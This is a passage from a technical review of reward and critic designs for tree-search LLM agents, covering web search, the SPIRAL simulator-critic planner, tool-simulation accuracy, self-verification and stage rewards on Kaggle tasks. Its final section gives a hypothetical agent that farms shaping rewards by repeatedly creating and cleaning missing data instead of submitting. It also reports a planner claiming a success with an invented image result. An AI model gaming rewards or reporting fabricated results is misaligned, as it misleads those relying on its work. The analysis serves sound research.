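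Their search is simpler than MCTS. It keeps a queue of reachable states, takes the most promising one, goes there and scores it. If the score is high enough, or the search has examined 20 states, it stops and the agent moves to the best state found. Otherwise it samples 20 proposals for the next action, keeps the five most frequent, and adds the resulting states to the queue with their parent's score, because scoring them immediately would require more resets. The search doesn't keep visit counts or average scores over a branch, so the single highest score determines where the agent goes.

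Such a rule needs a careful critic. GPT-4o reads the task, recent screenshots, the previous actions and the page address, and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1), has failed but is on the right track (0.5), or has simply failed (0). The program samples 20 of these verdicts and averages them to smooth out the critic's random errors. This applies self-consistency to the critic's judgments, whereas the self-consistency score in LATS counts how often the agent repeats an action.

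The average hides how much the verdicts vary. Twenty verdicts of "on the right track" give 0.5, and so do ten of "success" and ten of "failure". The first set consistently rates the task as half done, while the second is evenly split on whether the task is finished.

The agent could take at most five actions per task. Search helped with every combination of models:

| Benchmark | Agent | Critic | Without search | With search |
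|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 10.1% |

The results with weaker critics suggest that a weak agent's gains do not come entirely from a strong critic solving the task for it. Llama-3-70B kept about two-thirds of its gain when LLaVA, a smaller open model, replaced GPT-4o as the critic. GPT-4o-mini gained 5.3 points while grading its own work. Judging a page after reaching it seems easier than choosing the right action beforehand.

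But the gains were modest compared with those from other ways of improving a web agent. AgentOccam, which mainly improves the format of the pages the model receives and the actions it issues, reached 43.1% on WebArena without tree search. Koh and colleagues consider such improvements complementary to theirs but didn't test the combination.

### What the search budget buys

Koh and colleagues varied the number of states the search could examine on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, a somewhat easier subset on which GPT-4o succeeded 24.5% of the time without search. Examining up to five states per search raised the success rate by 7.5 points to 32.0%, and examining up to 20 raised it another five points to 37.0%.

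Most of the benefit came from trying a few actions and seeing what happened next, and deeper trees added little. With five branches per state, looking one action ahead gave 32.0%, two actions 35.0%, and five actions 37.0%.

They also used the same critic without a tree, to choose among complete attempts. Success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Five attempts use about as much compute as a tree search of five states, which reached 32.0%. At this small budget, most of the gain comes from the critic picking a good result, and the tree adds a couple of points. The tree's advantage grows with the budget because the search can abandon a bad attempt early.

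### A sparse true reward beats the dense critic

On the same 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues replaced the critic and left the rest of the search alone:

| Source of the score | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, average of 20 verdicts | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

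Averaging mattered as much as the choice of model. A single GPT-4o verdict did slightly worse than the average of 20 LLaVA verdicts, even though LLaVA could read only the current screenshot. A single verdict can take only three values, so many states tie, and one error can send the agent to the wrong page.

The benchmark's check, in the last row, beat the best dense critic by 6.5 points, or 13 tasks, even though it is a sparse reward with no credit for progress.

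The likely reason is that the tree is at most five actions deep, so sampling often reaches a successful state without much guidance. The agent then needs to recognise that state. A prompted critic may stop the search at a page that merely looks right, or rank the right page below another one, while the true check makes neither mistake. The true check's advantage would shrink on longer tasks, because the search would rarely reach a successful state. A critic could score above 43.5% if it recognised success perfectly and also measured progress, because the true check can't rank two unfinished attempts.

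### The trouble with acting for real

To get real observations, the agent has to take real actions. To return to an earlier state, Koh and colleagues reset the website and repeat every action from the start, because the browser's "back" button loses scroll positions and typed text. This repetition and up to 20 times as many model calls make the search slow. The search could also do harm on a live site, where some actions can't be undone.

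*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reduces these problems but does not remove them. It tries each return in a separate browser tab and compares the pages with stored copies before it commits. It postpones actions that look irreversible, such as pressing a "submit" button. If it takes one, it discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. With GPT-4o, *WebOperator* reached 54.6% on WebArena, compared with Koh and colleagues' 19.2%. Safer backtracking is only one possible cause of the improvement, because *WebOperator* also filters out invalid actions, merges duplicates and varies the prompts.

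### A critic that first checks whether the step worked

A prompted critic can give a high score to a promising page even when the agent's last step failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-MCTS*, guard against this with a two-part reward. Their tree consists of short plans, such as "filter the results by price", and a separate component carries out each plan with clicks and typing. The reward is

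$$R = r_{\text{micro}} \cdot r_{\text{macro}},$$

where $r_{\text{micro}}$ is 1 if the actions fulfilled the plan and 0 if they didn't, and $r_{\text{macro}}$ is an estimate of overall progress between 0 and 1, averaged over several evaluations. Suppose the price filter didn't take effect but the page still shows plausible products, and the progress estimate is 0.8. The product is 0, whereas an equal average of the two numbers would give 0.4. The danger is that one mistaken "not fulfilled" wipes out the score of a good step. After such a verdict the program rewrites the plan and tries again, which gives the branch another chance.

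*Plan-MCTS* reached 39.2% on WebArena with GPT-4o, about twice the result of Koh and colleagues. This gain can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the method also searches over plans instead of clicks, repairs failed plans and shortens the history the model reads. It leads WebPilot, an earlier MCTS agent (37.2%), by only two points, and WebPilot did much better on the map tasks (33.9% against 24.6%). Changing what the agent searches can matter as much as changing the score. *Mango* (2026) uses a website's overall structure to choose promising starting pages, and it beat its own MCTS variant by 5.2 to 17.1 points.

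*Web-Shepherd* (2025) comes closer to isolating the critic's effect because it uses no tree. Its process reward model scores five proposed actions at each step, and the agent executes the best one. On 165 WebArena tasks, this raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.6% to 34.6%. An untrained GPT-4o-mini critic improved it only slightly. In Koh and colleagues' search, the same untrained model raised its own success rate by more than half, but it had the advantage of judging pages the agent had already reached and averaging 20 verdicts. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the case for scoring actions after observing their results.

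## SPIRAL: a critic and a simulator in place of the environment

A tree search that runs every action before scoring it could make the same bank transfer several times before choosing a plan. Even on the copied websites that Koh and colleagues used, where mistakes did no real harm, resets and replays made the search slow.

The agent can avoid both problems by searching over results that a language model predicts, and acting only once it has a plan. *WebSynthesis* (2025) notes that web agents of this kind depend heavily on how realistic the predictions are.

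### RAP and the world of blocks

The forerunner, RAP, built by Hao and colleagues in 2023, uses the same language model as both agent and simulator. In Blocksworld, the model reads the current arrangement of blocks and a proposed move, then predicts what changes for the blocks involved. The program adds the new conditions to its description of the state, deletes those that no longer hold, and continues the rollout from there.

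Writing out the state also lets the program hide the earlier moves and present each intermediate arrangement as a new, shorter puzzle, which makes the last few steps much easier for the model.

With 20 iterations and the open model LLaMA-33B, RAP solved every two-step puzzle, 88% of four-step puzzles and 42% of six-step puzzles. Without search, the same model solved 17%, 2% and 0%, and GPT-4 solved 50%, 63% and 40%. On a larger set, with Llama-2 70B and 10 iterations, RAP's success rate fell from 76% on four-step puzzles to 9% on twelve-step puzzles. Prediction errors may have built up over the steps, or 10 iterations may have been too few, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

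Blocksworld is close to ideal for a simulator because the smaller test set has at most five blocks per puzzle, the rules are short, and the result of a move follows from the description alone. The output of a tool that books flights or reads images is much harder to predict.

### One model under three prompts

SPIRAL, which Zhang and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, simulates tools of this harder kind. One language model acts as Planner, Simulator and Critic, with a different prompt for each role. The Planner receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the plan so far, and generates the next tool call or "finish". The Simulator receives the request and the call, and generates a plausible one-line result. The Critic receives the request and the plan, and returns a score between 0 and 1 with a brief justification.

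In each of 50 iterations, the search selects a leaf by UCT with an exploration constant of 1.5. The Planner then writes one action, the Simulator supplies its result and the Critic scores the new state. This one-step lookahead replaces the rollout. The program then backs up

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{\text{ref}},$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ reflects whether the action is valid, $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the Critic's score, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

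Zhang and colleagues describe $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ as the merit of the proposed action, but they prompt the Critic to judge whether the whole plan so far is coherent, making progress and likely to succeed. The score is therefore closer to a value estimate than their description suggests. In their pseudocode, the Critic also takes the simulated result as input, so an invented result can raise or lower the score.

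### A bank transfer in the loop

One of SPIRAL's test requests is to repay a $1,000 debt to a friend whose account is at Chase. The available tool, `online_banking`, takes an instruction and the name of a bank. The scores below are made up, with $R_{\text{base}}$ assumed to be 1 for any well-formed call.

Suppose the Planner writes a call that names Chase as the bank, the Simulator confirms the transfer, and the Critic gives the plan 0.9. The reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. In another iteration, the Planner gives the bank as "user's bank", a mistake the model made when it planned without search. A real banking tool would probably reject this call, but the Simulator is instructed to produce a plausible result and has no rule about errors, so it may well confirm the transfer. If the Critic lowers its score to 0.3 for the missing name, the reward is 0.65. If it doesn't and gives 0.8, the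 reward is 0.90, close to the 0.95 for the correct call.

The formula also weakens the Critic's influence. The Critic scores the two calls 0.6 apart, but blending halves that gap to 0.3. When every action is valid, an exploration constant of 1.5 therefore has the same effect as a constant of 3 applied to the Critic's scores alone. If these were the only two branches and their averages stayed at 0.95 and 0.65, about 14 of 50 iterations would go to the wrong call, compared with about eight using the unblended scores.

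It is unclear how much SPIRAL's trees branch. The Planner adds one child to a leaf, and in the printed pseudocode the search always continues past a node that has a child, which taken literally produces a single chain. The code presumably allows several children per node, because Zhang and colleagues describe some of their trees as wide. But many siblings are probably near-duplicates, because the Planner's prompt doesn't list the actions already tried from that state, and the Planner runs at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

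The search never tests whether a plan works. The formal description includes a terminal reward for success, but the pseudocode omits this check. When the search reaches a finished plan or the depth limit, the pseudocode backs up what a comment describes as a low value for dead ends. SPIRAL therefore returns a plan that its own model scores highly but that may not succeed.

### The comparison with LATS

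Zhang and colleagues tested SPIRAL on two parts of TaskBench, a benchmark of requests that require one or more tools. DailyLifeAPIs covers errands such as booking and shopping, and HuggingFace covers chains of machine-learning models. Each of five runs drew 121 tasks from DailyLifeAPIs and 500 from HuggingFace.

The comparison with LATS and other agents is cascaded. A chain-of-thought baseline, in which the model reasons step by step and writes one plan without search, attempts every task first. Each other method then attempts only the tasks that the baseline failed, and its reported accuracy includes the baseline's successes. With Llama 4 Maverick on DailyLifeAPIs, LATS reached 67.4% and SPIRAL 83.6%. The baseline had already solved about 58%, so LATS rescued roughly a fifth of the failures and SPIRAL three-fifths. The other models show the same order on DailyLifeAPIs:

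| Model | Baseline alone | With LATS | With SPIRAL | Failures rescued by LATS | Failures rescued by SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.0% | 67.4% | 83.6% | 22% | 61% |
| Phi 4 14B | 85.7% | 87.8% | 96.2% | 15% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89.7% | 96.5% | 99.7% | 66% | 97% |

(The last two columns assume that the cascade used the same baseline results as the main comparison.)

Any method gains something from a second attempt. ReAct, which doesn't search, reached 61.6% with Llama 4 Maverick in the same cascade, so search itself added about six points for LATS and 22 for SPIRAL. A cascade also requires a record of which tasks the baseline failed, which wouldn't be available in actual use. This helped SPIRAL little, since it scored 83.3% when it handled every task itself.

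LATS worked under less favourable conditions than SPIRAL, which ran as its designers had tuned it. The LATS critic presumably had no real observations to work from, since Zhang and colleagues leave running the tools to future work. They gave LATS 25 iterations and two candidate actions per state, each at most half of what Zhou and colleagues used on HotPotQA. Each LATS iteration continues to the end of the task, though, so its 25 iterations are not necessarily less work than SPIRAL's 50.

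The compute figures are harder to assess. Fifty iterations with three roles require up to 150 sequential model calls, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRAL is slower than writing a single plan. They also report that it used fewer tokens than sampling three or five plans and taking the most common answer. This is surprising because every Planner call includes the tool descriptions. Perhaps many searches stopped early, although the pseudocode has no rule for doing so.

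### What the ablations support

The ablations are the best evidence about the dense reward. The table adds the chain-of-thought baseline, which Zhang and colleagues report separately.

| Version | Llama 3.3 70B, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 3.3 70B, HuggingFace | Llama 4 Maverick, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 4 Maverick, HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one plan | 94.87% | 92.48% | 57.95% | 76.43% |
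| Plain MCTS, 15 iterations | 87.60% | 89.68% | 79.84% | 73.80% |
| Plain MCTS, 50 iterations | 86.28% | 89.44% | 80.16% | 73.44% |
| SPIRAL with uniform rewards | 88.27% | 89.12% | 79.01% | 74.44% |
| SPIRAL without the Simulator | 92.89% | 69.48% | 80.99% | 55.28% |
| SPIRAL | 98.35% | 97.44% | 83.30% | 93.04% |

Giving every valid plan the same reward lowers Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by ten points on DailyLifeAPIs and eight on HuggingFace, to about the level of plain MCTS. Increasing plain MCTS from 15 to 50 iterations changes its accuracy by little more than the variation between runs.

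Both weakened searches did worse than the same model writing one plan without search. LATS without its critic had a similar problem on HotPotQA. The ten-point drop therefore measures how much a tree depends on its scores, while the gain over not searching is 3.5 points on DailyLifeAPIs and 5.0 on HuggingFace.

With Llama 4 Maverick, however, most of SPIRAL's gain on DailyLifeAPIs came without any useful reward. The baseline solved 58% of tasks, and SPIRAL with uniform rewards solved 79%. The Critic's scores added another four points, about as much as results varied between runs. Perhaps this model mainly benefited from planning one call at a time. On HuggingFace, by contrast, SPIRAL with uniform rewards did slightly worse than the baseline, and the Critic's scores added almost 19 points.

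Removing the Simulator hurts most on HuggingFace, where Llama 3.3 70B drops to 69%. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the search needs a grounded model of the world, but the baseline solved 92% without a simulator. The drop more likely comes from how the search passes information between steps. Many HuggingFace tasks are pipelines, such as turning a text file into speech and then cleaning up the audio. The Planner has instructions to copy the previous tool's output into the next call, and without the Simulator there is no output to copy. A model writing the whole plan at once can make up a file name and reuse it. The ablation shows that SPIRAL needs some output at every step, but not that the output has to be accurate. A fixed rule that returned `output.wav` after every audio step might have done nearly as well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try one.

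SPIRAL tests $\alpha$ at 0, 0.5 and 1 and reports that 0 and 1 performed significantly worse than 0.5, but gives no figures. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the Critic's score and should resemble uniform rewards. The figure for $\alpha = 0$ would have been more informative, because it would show how well the Critic guides the search without the validity check.

### How SPIRAL's successes and failures came about

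All these percentages depend on what counts as a solved task, which Zhang and colleagues don't define precisely. They mention a prompt for the final evaluation, so a language model probably judges whether a task is solved, but their appendix doesn't include that prompt.

Some of SPIRAL's example successes are doubtful. In one, the user asks for the colour of a car in an image and names the visual question-answering tool as the one to use. LATS calls an object detector and then the question-answering tool, and fails. SPIRAL calls only the object detector and reports that the car is red, which counts as a success. No tool processed an image, so the colour was made up. It may come from the Simulator's prompt, which includes a red sports car in a sample output. In another example, the user asks to classify a table in an image and then detect the objects. SPIRAL only classifies the table, but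 this also counts as a success because the second step was judged unnecessary.

The appendix also analyses 20 failures with Llama 3.3 70B, which appear to be all the failures of one run. SPIRAL chose a similar but wrong tool in seven, put the steps in the wrong order in six, set a wrong parameter in four, and stopped too early in three. In one of these three, the request contained eight errands, but SPIRAL only installed Photoshop before declaring the task complete. The Critic had given this partial plan a moderately positive score, and with eight possible ways to begin, 50 iterations were too few to build a full plan.

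The three roles can fail together. In one case, the user wanted to play `example.mp4`, but the Planner wrote `movie.mp4`. A real player would have reported a missing file. The Simulator predicted successful playback, and the Critic gave the plan a high score. Zhang and colleagues explain that neither the Simulator nor the Critic had access to the correct plan. But the Critic had both the user's request and the plan in its prompt, so it could have noticed the mismatch without feedback from the environment.

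### How accurately language models simulate tools

A simulator can sometimes predict a tool call's result from the call alone. For example, a text-to-speech call will produce an audio file. Other calls return information that the agent doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues introduce SPIRAL with a task in which the right action depends on the weather. A simulator can help check that the plan looks up the forecast before acting, but it can only guess the forecast, and the rest of the plan may depend on that guess.

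Zhang and colleagues haven't compared the Simulator's predictions with real tool outputs, which they call a crucial next step. SPIRAL's high accuracy can't be evidence of a strong match, though they suggest it is, because a plan could earn its score without any tool running.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *EnvSimBench*. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund management system, and recorded what each call did. They then asked seven models to predict the tool's feedback and the resulting state. Each model received the complete current state and the tool's code, which is far more than SPIRAL's Simulator gets.

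| Changes the call makes to the state | Calls | New state exactly right | Feedback exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 99–100% | 71–84% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% | 80–96% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 65–81.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 26–74% |

The ranges for the new state cover all seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The ranges for feedback leave out two models that often used the wrong format. The models in the table answered without extended reasoning. Under exact matching, one wrong timestamp makes a whole prediction count as incorrect, so a more forgiving measure would give higher figures.

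Even so, a model can give correct feedback while predicting the wrong state, and this matters for search. When a call made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly correct feedback in 50 to 64% of cases. A critic that reads only the feedback would miss the error, which would carry into any later predictions based on that state. SPIRAL keeps only the text of the plan instead of a detailed state, so it has no record of, say, an account balance reduced by a transfer.

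These results weaken the main argument for simulation. The models did best on calls that change nothing, which an agent can usually just run, and worst on calls that change several things at once, where a safe trial beforehand would be most useful.

Errors also accumulate along a plan. Although SPIRAL looks only one step ahead from each node, the sixth step of a plan depends on five earlier predictions. If each prediction were good enough 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be good enough 59% of the time. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that language-model simulators become substantially less accurate as simulated sequences get longer.

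A simulator with better instructions can catch some bad calls. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts its simulator to check first that the tool exists and the required parameters are present, and to return an error if not. This check would not have caught `movie.mp4`, which is well-formed but has the wrong content. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator with a separate component for checking arguments, detected all syntactic errors with each of three models, but only 63 to 71% of errors in meaning.

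Another remedy is to reuse real outputs. In *Firefly* (2026), a program looks for the agent's call in a store of recorded tool responses. If it finds only similar calls, a language model adapts their outputs, unless the new call differs in meaning from all of them, in which case the model returns an error. Exact copies of real outputs made up 78.9% of the responses the agent received. This keeps the simulation close to reality, but a search that proposes unusual calls would often get errors where the real tool would have worked.

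Overall realism may be the wrong goal when simulating web pages. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that a simulator should help an agent tell apart the outcomes of competing actions. Simulators are usually trained to reproduce the next page, which the paper argues neither teaches nor tests this ability. A predicted page could match the real one almost everywhere and still miss the one line showing that a price filter didn't work.

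### When one model proposes and judges

In SPIRAL the same model writes the plan and scores it, so an error about how a tool works will probably affect both. The Critic runs at temperature 0, so scoring the same plan again would repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a model gains from checking its own answers. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. The gain falls to six points if the checker accepts 70% of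 the wrong ones.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers when these came from themselves or their own family. Similarly, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing answers by agreement among different models worked better than having a single model judge its own, on all seven benchmarks. Some of that advantage may come from using several models instead of one, rather than from avoiding shared errors.

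The pattern isn't universal, so a different model isn't necessarily a better critic. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematical proofs step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own work. But Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct no matter which model had written them, and all three models tested found errors more easily in the weakest model's work.

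None of these studies tested tool planning, and Zhang and colleagues didn't try SPIRAL with a critic from another family. SPIRAL's results with Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 may overstate what the same critic would add to a newer model. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from self-checking in older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which rarely check their work unless told to. Models trained for extended reasoning, such as Qwen3, already do so in most of their answers and gained almost nothing from a separate check.

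## Three reward designs compared on one benchmark

The systems compared earlier, SPIRAL and LATS, differed in much more than the reward. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the reward's effect by testing a terminal reward, a prompted critic and hand-written stage rewards on the same tasks, with the same tools and language models.

The tasks are 15 competitions from Kaggle, a website where contestants train a model on one table of data and submit predictions for another. The agent has 61 tools for loading and cleaning data, transforming columns, fitting models and saving predictions, but it can't write code. A full solution takes 20 or more tool calls. Each node of the search tree stores the tables and models that its call produced, and later calls can read everything stored above them on the path. The search can therefore return to an earlier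 state without resetting or replaying anything.

### Ten stages, each paid once

The version with stage rewards, MCTS-Shaped, pays the agent for completing ten stages:

1. Load the training data.
2. Load the test data.
3. Combine the two tables, so that later changes apply to both.
4. Clean the data until no values are missing.
5. Encode all category columns properly without creating an excessive number of new columns.
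6. Split the table back into training and test data.
7. Separate the training data into input columns and the column to predict.
8. Extract the input columns of the test data.
9. Fit a model. This reward is proportional to the model's cross-validation score, which measures how well it predicts training data held back from fitting.
10. Make predictions and save a valid submission file.

Ordinary code checks each stage by inspecting the stored objects and the tool logs. The agent receives a reward for each stage only once per path, and only if it has completed all earlier stages. An agent that loads the same file five times receives one reward. An agent that cleans the training table before combining it with the test table receives nothing for the cleaning yet. The search backs up each reward to every node on the path.

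All the MCTS variants also apply a penalty of 0.1 per level of depth to discourage long, unproductive sequences. If the penalty grows with each level, as this description suggests, a node 20 calls deep loses two points. With a terminal reward, only the penalty distinguishes one branch's average from another's before the first success, so shallow branches score highest even though the task needs a deep one.

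Hierarchical MCTS runs a separate search for each stage, with a pass-or-fail reward for each. It collects every solution to a stage up to a depth limit and starts the next search from those solutions. If a stage has no solution, the whole search ends. At each stage the agent sees only the relevant tools, for example six for loading data instead of all 61. A coding agent assigned the tools to the stages, and one of the researchers corrected its mistakes.

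The other two searches are a version of LATS and MCTS-Outcome, which rewards only fitting a model or producing a valid submission.

### What the stage rewards gained

Chittepu and colleagues ran each method ten times per challenge. They recorded the share of runs that produced a valid solution and the median leaderboard percentile of the ten runs (higher is better). For six challenges, they used GPT-4.1-mini and submitted the predictions to Kaggle. For all 15, they used a smaller sample of the data and graded the predictions themselves. The table gives medians across challenges. ReAct-Code is an agent that writes Python instead of calling the tools.

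| Method | GPT-4.1-mini, 6 challenges on Kaggle: valid runs | Percentile | GPT-4o, 15 challenges graded internally: valid runs | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.35 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| LATS | 0.35 | 0 | 0.6 | 7.17 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 7.12 |
| MCTS-Shaped | 0.7 | 18.32 | 0.8 | 9.36 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | 0.65 | 20.80 | 0.7 | 17.10 |
| ReAct-Code | 0.9 | 32.51 | not tested | not tested |

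With GPT-4.1-mini, stage rewards doubled the share of valid runs compared with LATS. The gap was much smaller with GPT-4o, which often finished without them. Newer models might need even less guidance, but Chittepu and colleagues left out GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 because of their cost.

Invalid runs apparently count as zero, so the median percentiles partly reflect how many runs were valid. A method with fewer than five valid runs out of ten gets a median of zero, however good those runs were. On two banking challenges, LATS finished exactly five valid runs and got medians of 13.47 and 14.91. Each median is halfway between zero and the lowest valid score, so LATS's weakest valid runs reached about the 27th and 30th percentiles. MCTS-Shaped finished all ten runs on both challenges, and its medians were about the same as those weakest LATS runs, at 27.65 and 29.87. The stage rewards helped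 the agent finish, but there is little sign on these two challenges that they led to better models.

The internal grading is also unreliable for some challenges. In a separate test of all 15 challenges with GPT-4.1-mini, MCTS-Shaped and Hierarchical MCTS both reached the 100th percentile at predicting the tempo of songs under the internal grading, but only 5.03 and 0.19 on Kaggle. Hierarchical MCTS has three perfect scores with GPT-4o, including one for the song challenge. If all three were as inflated as its GPT-4.1-mini result, its median would be 0.27 instead of 17.10, below that of LATS. Chittepu and colleagues consider the internal grading a reasonable proxy for Kaggle's, and the methods did rank similarly under both, but the size of the GPT-4o gains is doubtful.

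Costs differed more clearly. Across 50 runs on five challenges with GPT-4.1-mini, LATS cost $75.02, Hierarchical MCTS $22.42, MCTS-Shaped $18.59, MCTS-Outcome $12.86 and ReAct $7.08. Chittepu and colleagues report that LATS cost 3.5 times as much as the two stronger variants. Unlike the stage checks, the critic needs a model call to read the growing history.

Search compares less favourably on cost per valid run. If the costs and success rates come from the same runs, each valid run cost about $6.82 with LATS, $0.66 with Hierarchical MCTS, $0.62 with MCTS-Shaped and $0.51 with ReAct. On average, repeating ReAct until it produced a valid file would therefore have been slightly cheaper than searching with stage rewards. But ReAct never finished the taxi-fare challenge in ten attempts, while Hierarchical MCTS finished it eight times.

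### Why the critic did badly

Chittepu and colleagues attribute LATS's poor results to inconsistent critic scores. As messages and stored objects accumulate, the critic's input grows, and its scores can lead the search to favor failed branches over successful ones.

One of their logs, from a challenge about passengers on a fictional spaceship, shows how this happens. The agent tried to fit a model, but the column to predict had missing values, and the critic gave the attempt 4 out of 10. The score rose to 5 when the agent removed the affected rows and to 6 when it prepared the data again. The agent then fitted a model with a cross-validation accuracy of about 80%, but the score stayed at 6. LATS then favoured other branches, and the run ended without a valid solution.

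This critic's scores were inconsistent and also insensitive to progress. In one successful run, it gave 7 after the agent fitted a model, 7 after the evaluation and 7 after the predictions, so the scores did not favor the later states. Its written comments also repeatedly mentioned errors that the agent had already fixed. A critic that grades the whole history can lower a branch's score for an early mistake even after the agent has corrected it, whereas the stage checks test whether the data and model have the required properties.

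A critic with the list of stages and several votes per node would have made the comparison fairer, and might have done much better. The prompt asked the critic to judge whether the attempt was heading towards a trained model and a valid submission, but didn't give it the ten stages, which were built into MCTS-Shaped's reward. Chittepu and colleagues also dropped the self-consistency term from LATS's value, because the agent usually proposed only a few distinct actions. The logs contain one score per step, although averaging many verdicts had helped Koh and colleagues.

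### Other differences between the methods

The MCTS variants also gave the agent written feedback when a stage failed, such as a list of columns that still needed encoding. Chittepu and colleagues found that this feedback made valid runs more consistent. LATS didn't have this feedback, although its agent could apparently read the critic's comments.

MCTS-Outcome did give its agent feedback, but it appears from the logs to have been less useful than the feedback in MCTS-Shaped. After encoding some columns, the MCTS-Outcome agent received only the message "Modeling is still in progress". At a similar point, the MCTS-Shaped agent received the names of three columns that needed attention. So even the comparison between terminal and stage rewards mixes the effect of the scores with the effect of better instructions.

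The terminal reward was also at a disadvantage because none of the methods used rollouts. Running to the end of a task was impractical, and even three to five extra steps were too many, so MCTS-Outcome could find a success only by expanding the tree until it reached one. Djuhera and colleagues recovered most of the benefit of a hand-written score by playing continuations to the end, but nobody has tried that on these tasks.

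Hiding irrelevant tools accounts for much of Hierarchical MCTS's success. On five challenges with GPT-4.1-mini, its median share of valid runs was 0.8 with tool masking and 0.3 without it, and its median percentile fell from 21.10 to zero. Without masking, it did no better than ReAct (0.3) and much worse than MCTS-Shaped, which had 0.7 with all the tools available. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that masking and subtask decomposition are both critical, but the experiment supports this only for masking. Testing MCTS-Shaped with the same masking would have helped separate the effects of masking and decomposition.

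ReAct-Code, which uses no search tree, beat every planner's median and achieved the best percentile on all six challenges. It had up to ten attempts to improve its program using the errors and output from running it. It could also use any modelling method, while the planners had a fixed set of tools, and the underlying model may have seen solutions to these competitions in training. Even so, letting the agent write code was the better choice for someone who just wants good predictions. The stage rewards mainly helped with a difficulty that the restricted tools had created.

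The hand-written checks can also miss errors. In one MCTS-Outcome run, the agent accidentally dropped some rows of the test data and then saved its predictions. The run counted as a success, but the file had the wrong number of rows and scored zero.

### Adding rewards without changing the best plan

Stage rewards raise an older problem from reinforcement learning. If a designer adds rewards for progress, the plan that earns the most may no longer be the plan that best achieves the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to the form of the added rewards, and found a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

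$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a rise in potential adds to the agent's reward by the amount of the rise, and a fall subtracts by the amount of the fall. The potential can be almost any function of the state, such as closeness to the goal or the number of subgoals reached.

Suppose an agent receives a real reward of 1 for submitting its predictions, and the designer adds 0.3 each time it clears the missing values from the data. The agent can create new missing values by adding a lagged column, which copies each value one row down and leaves the first row empty. Filling the gap earns another 0.3. An agent that cleans the data five times and never submits earns 1.5, more than the 1.3 for cleaning once and submitting.

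Suppose instead that clean data has a potential of 0.3, while dirty data and the submitted state have a potential of zero. Creating a missing value then reduces the reward by 0.3, so the loop earns nothing. According to *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the key observation behind shaping is that it leaves the total reward around a loop unchanged.

| Plan | Real reward | With 0.3 for each cleaning | With potential differences |
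|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once and submit | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Clean five times, adding missing values in between, and never submit | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The second plan still earns 0.3 because it stops with clean data. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the general formula for an attempt $\tau$ of $H$ steps:

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^H\phi(s_H) - \phi(s_0)$$

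All the potentials in between cancel. The starting potential $\phi(s_0)$ is the same for every plan, but the final one can differ. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the original proof covers only tasks that go on forever or have a single absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1, the final term shrinks to zero. With a single end state, it is the same for every plan that gets there. Neither case applies to a search that stops partway. In the example, if clean data had a potential of 1.2, stopping there would score 1.2, more than the 1.0 for submitting.

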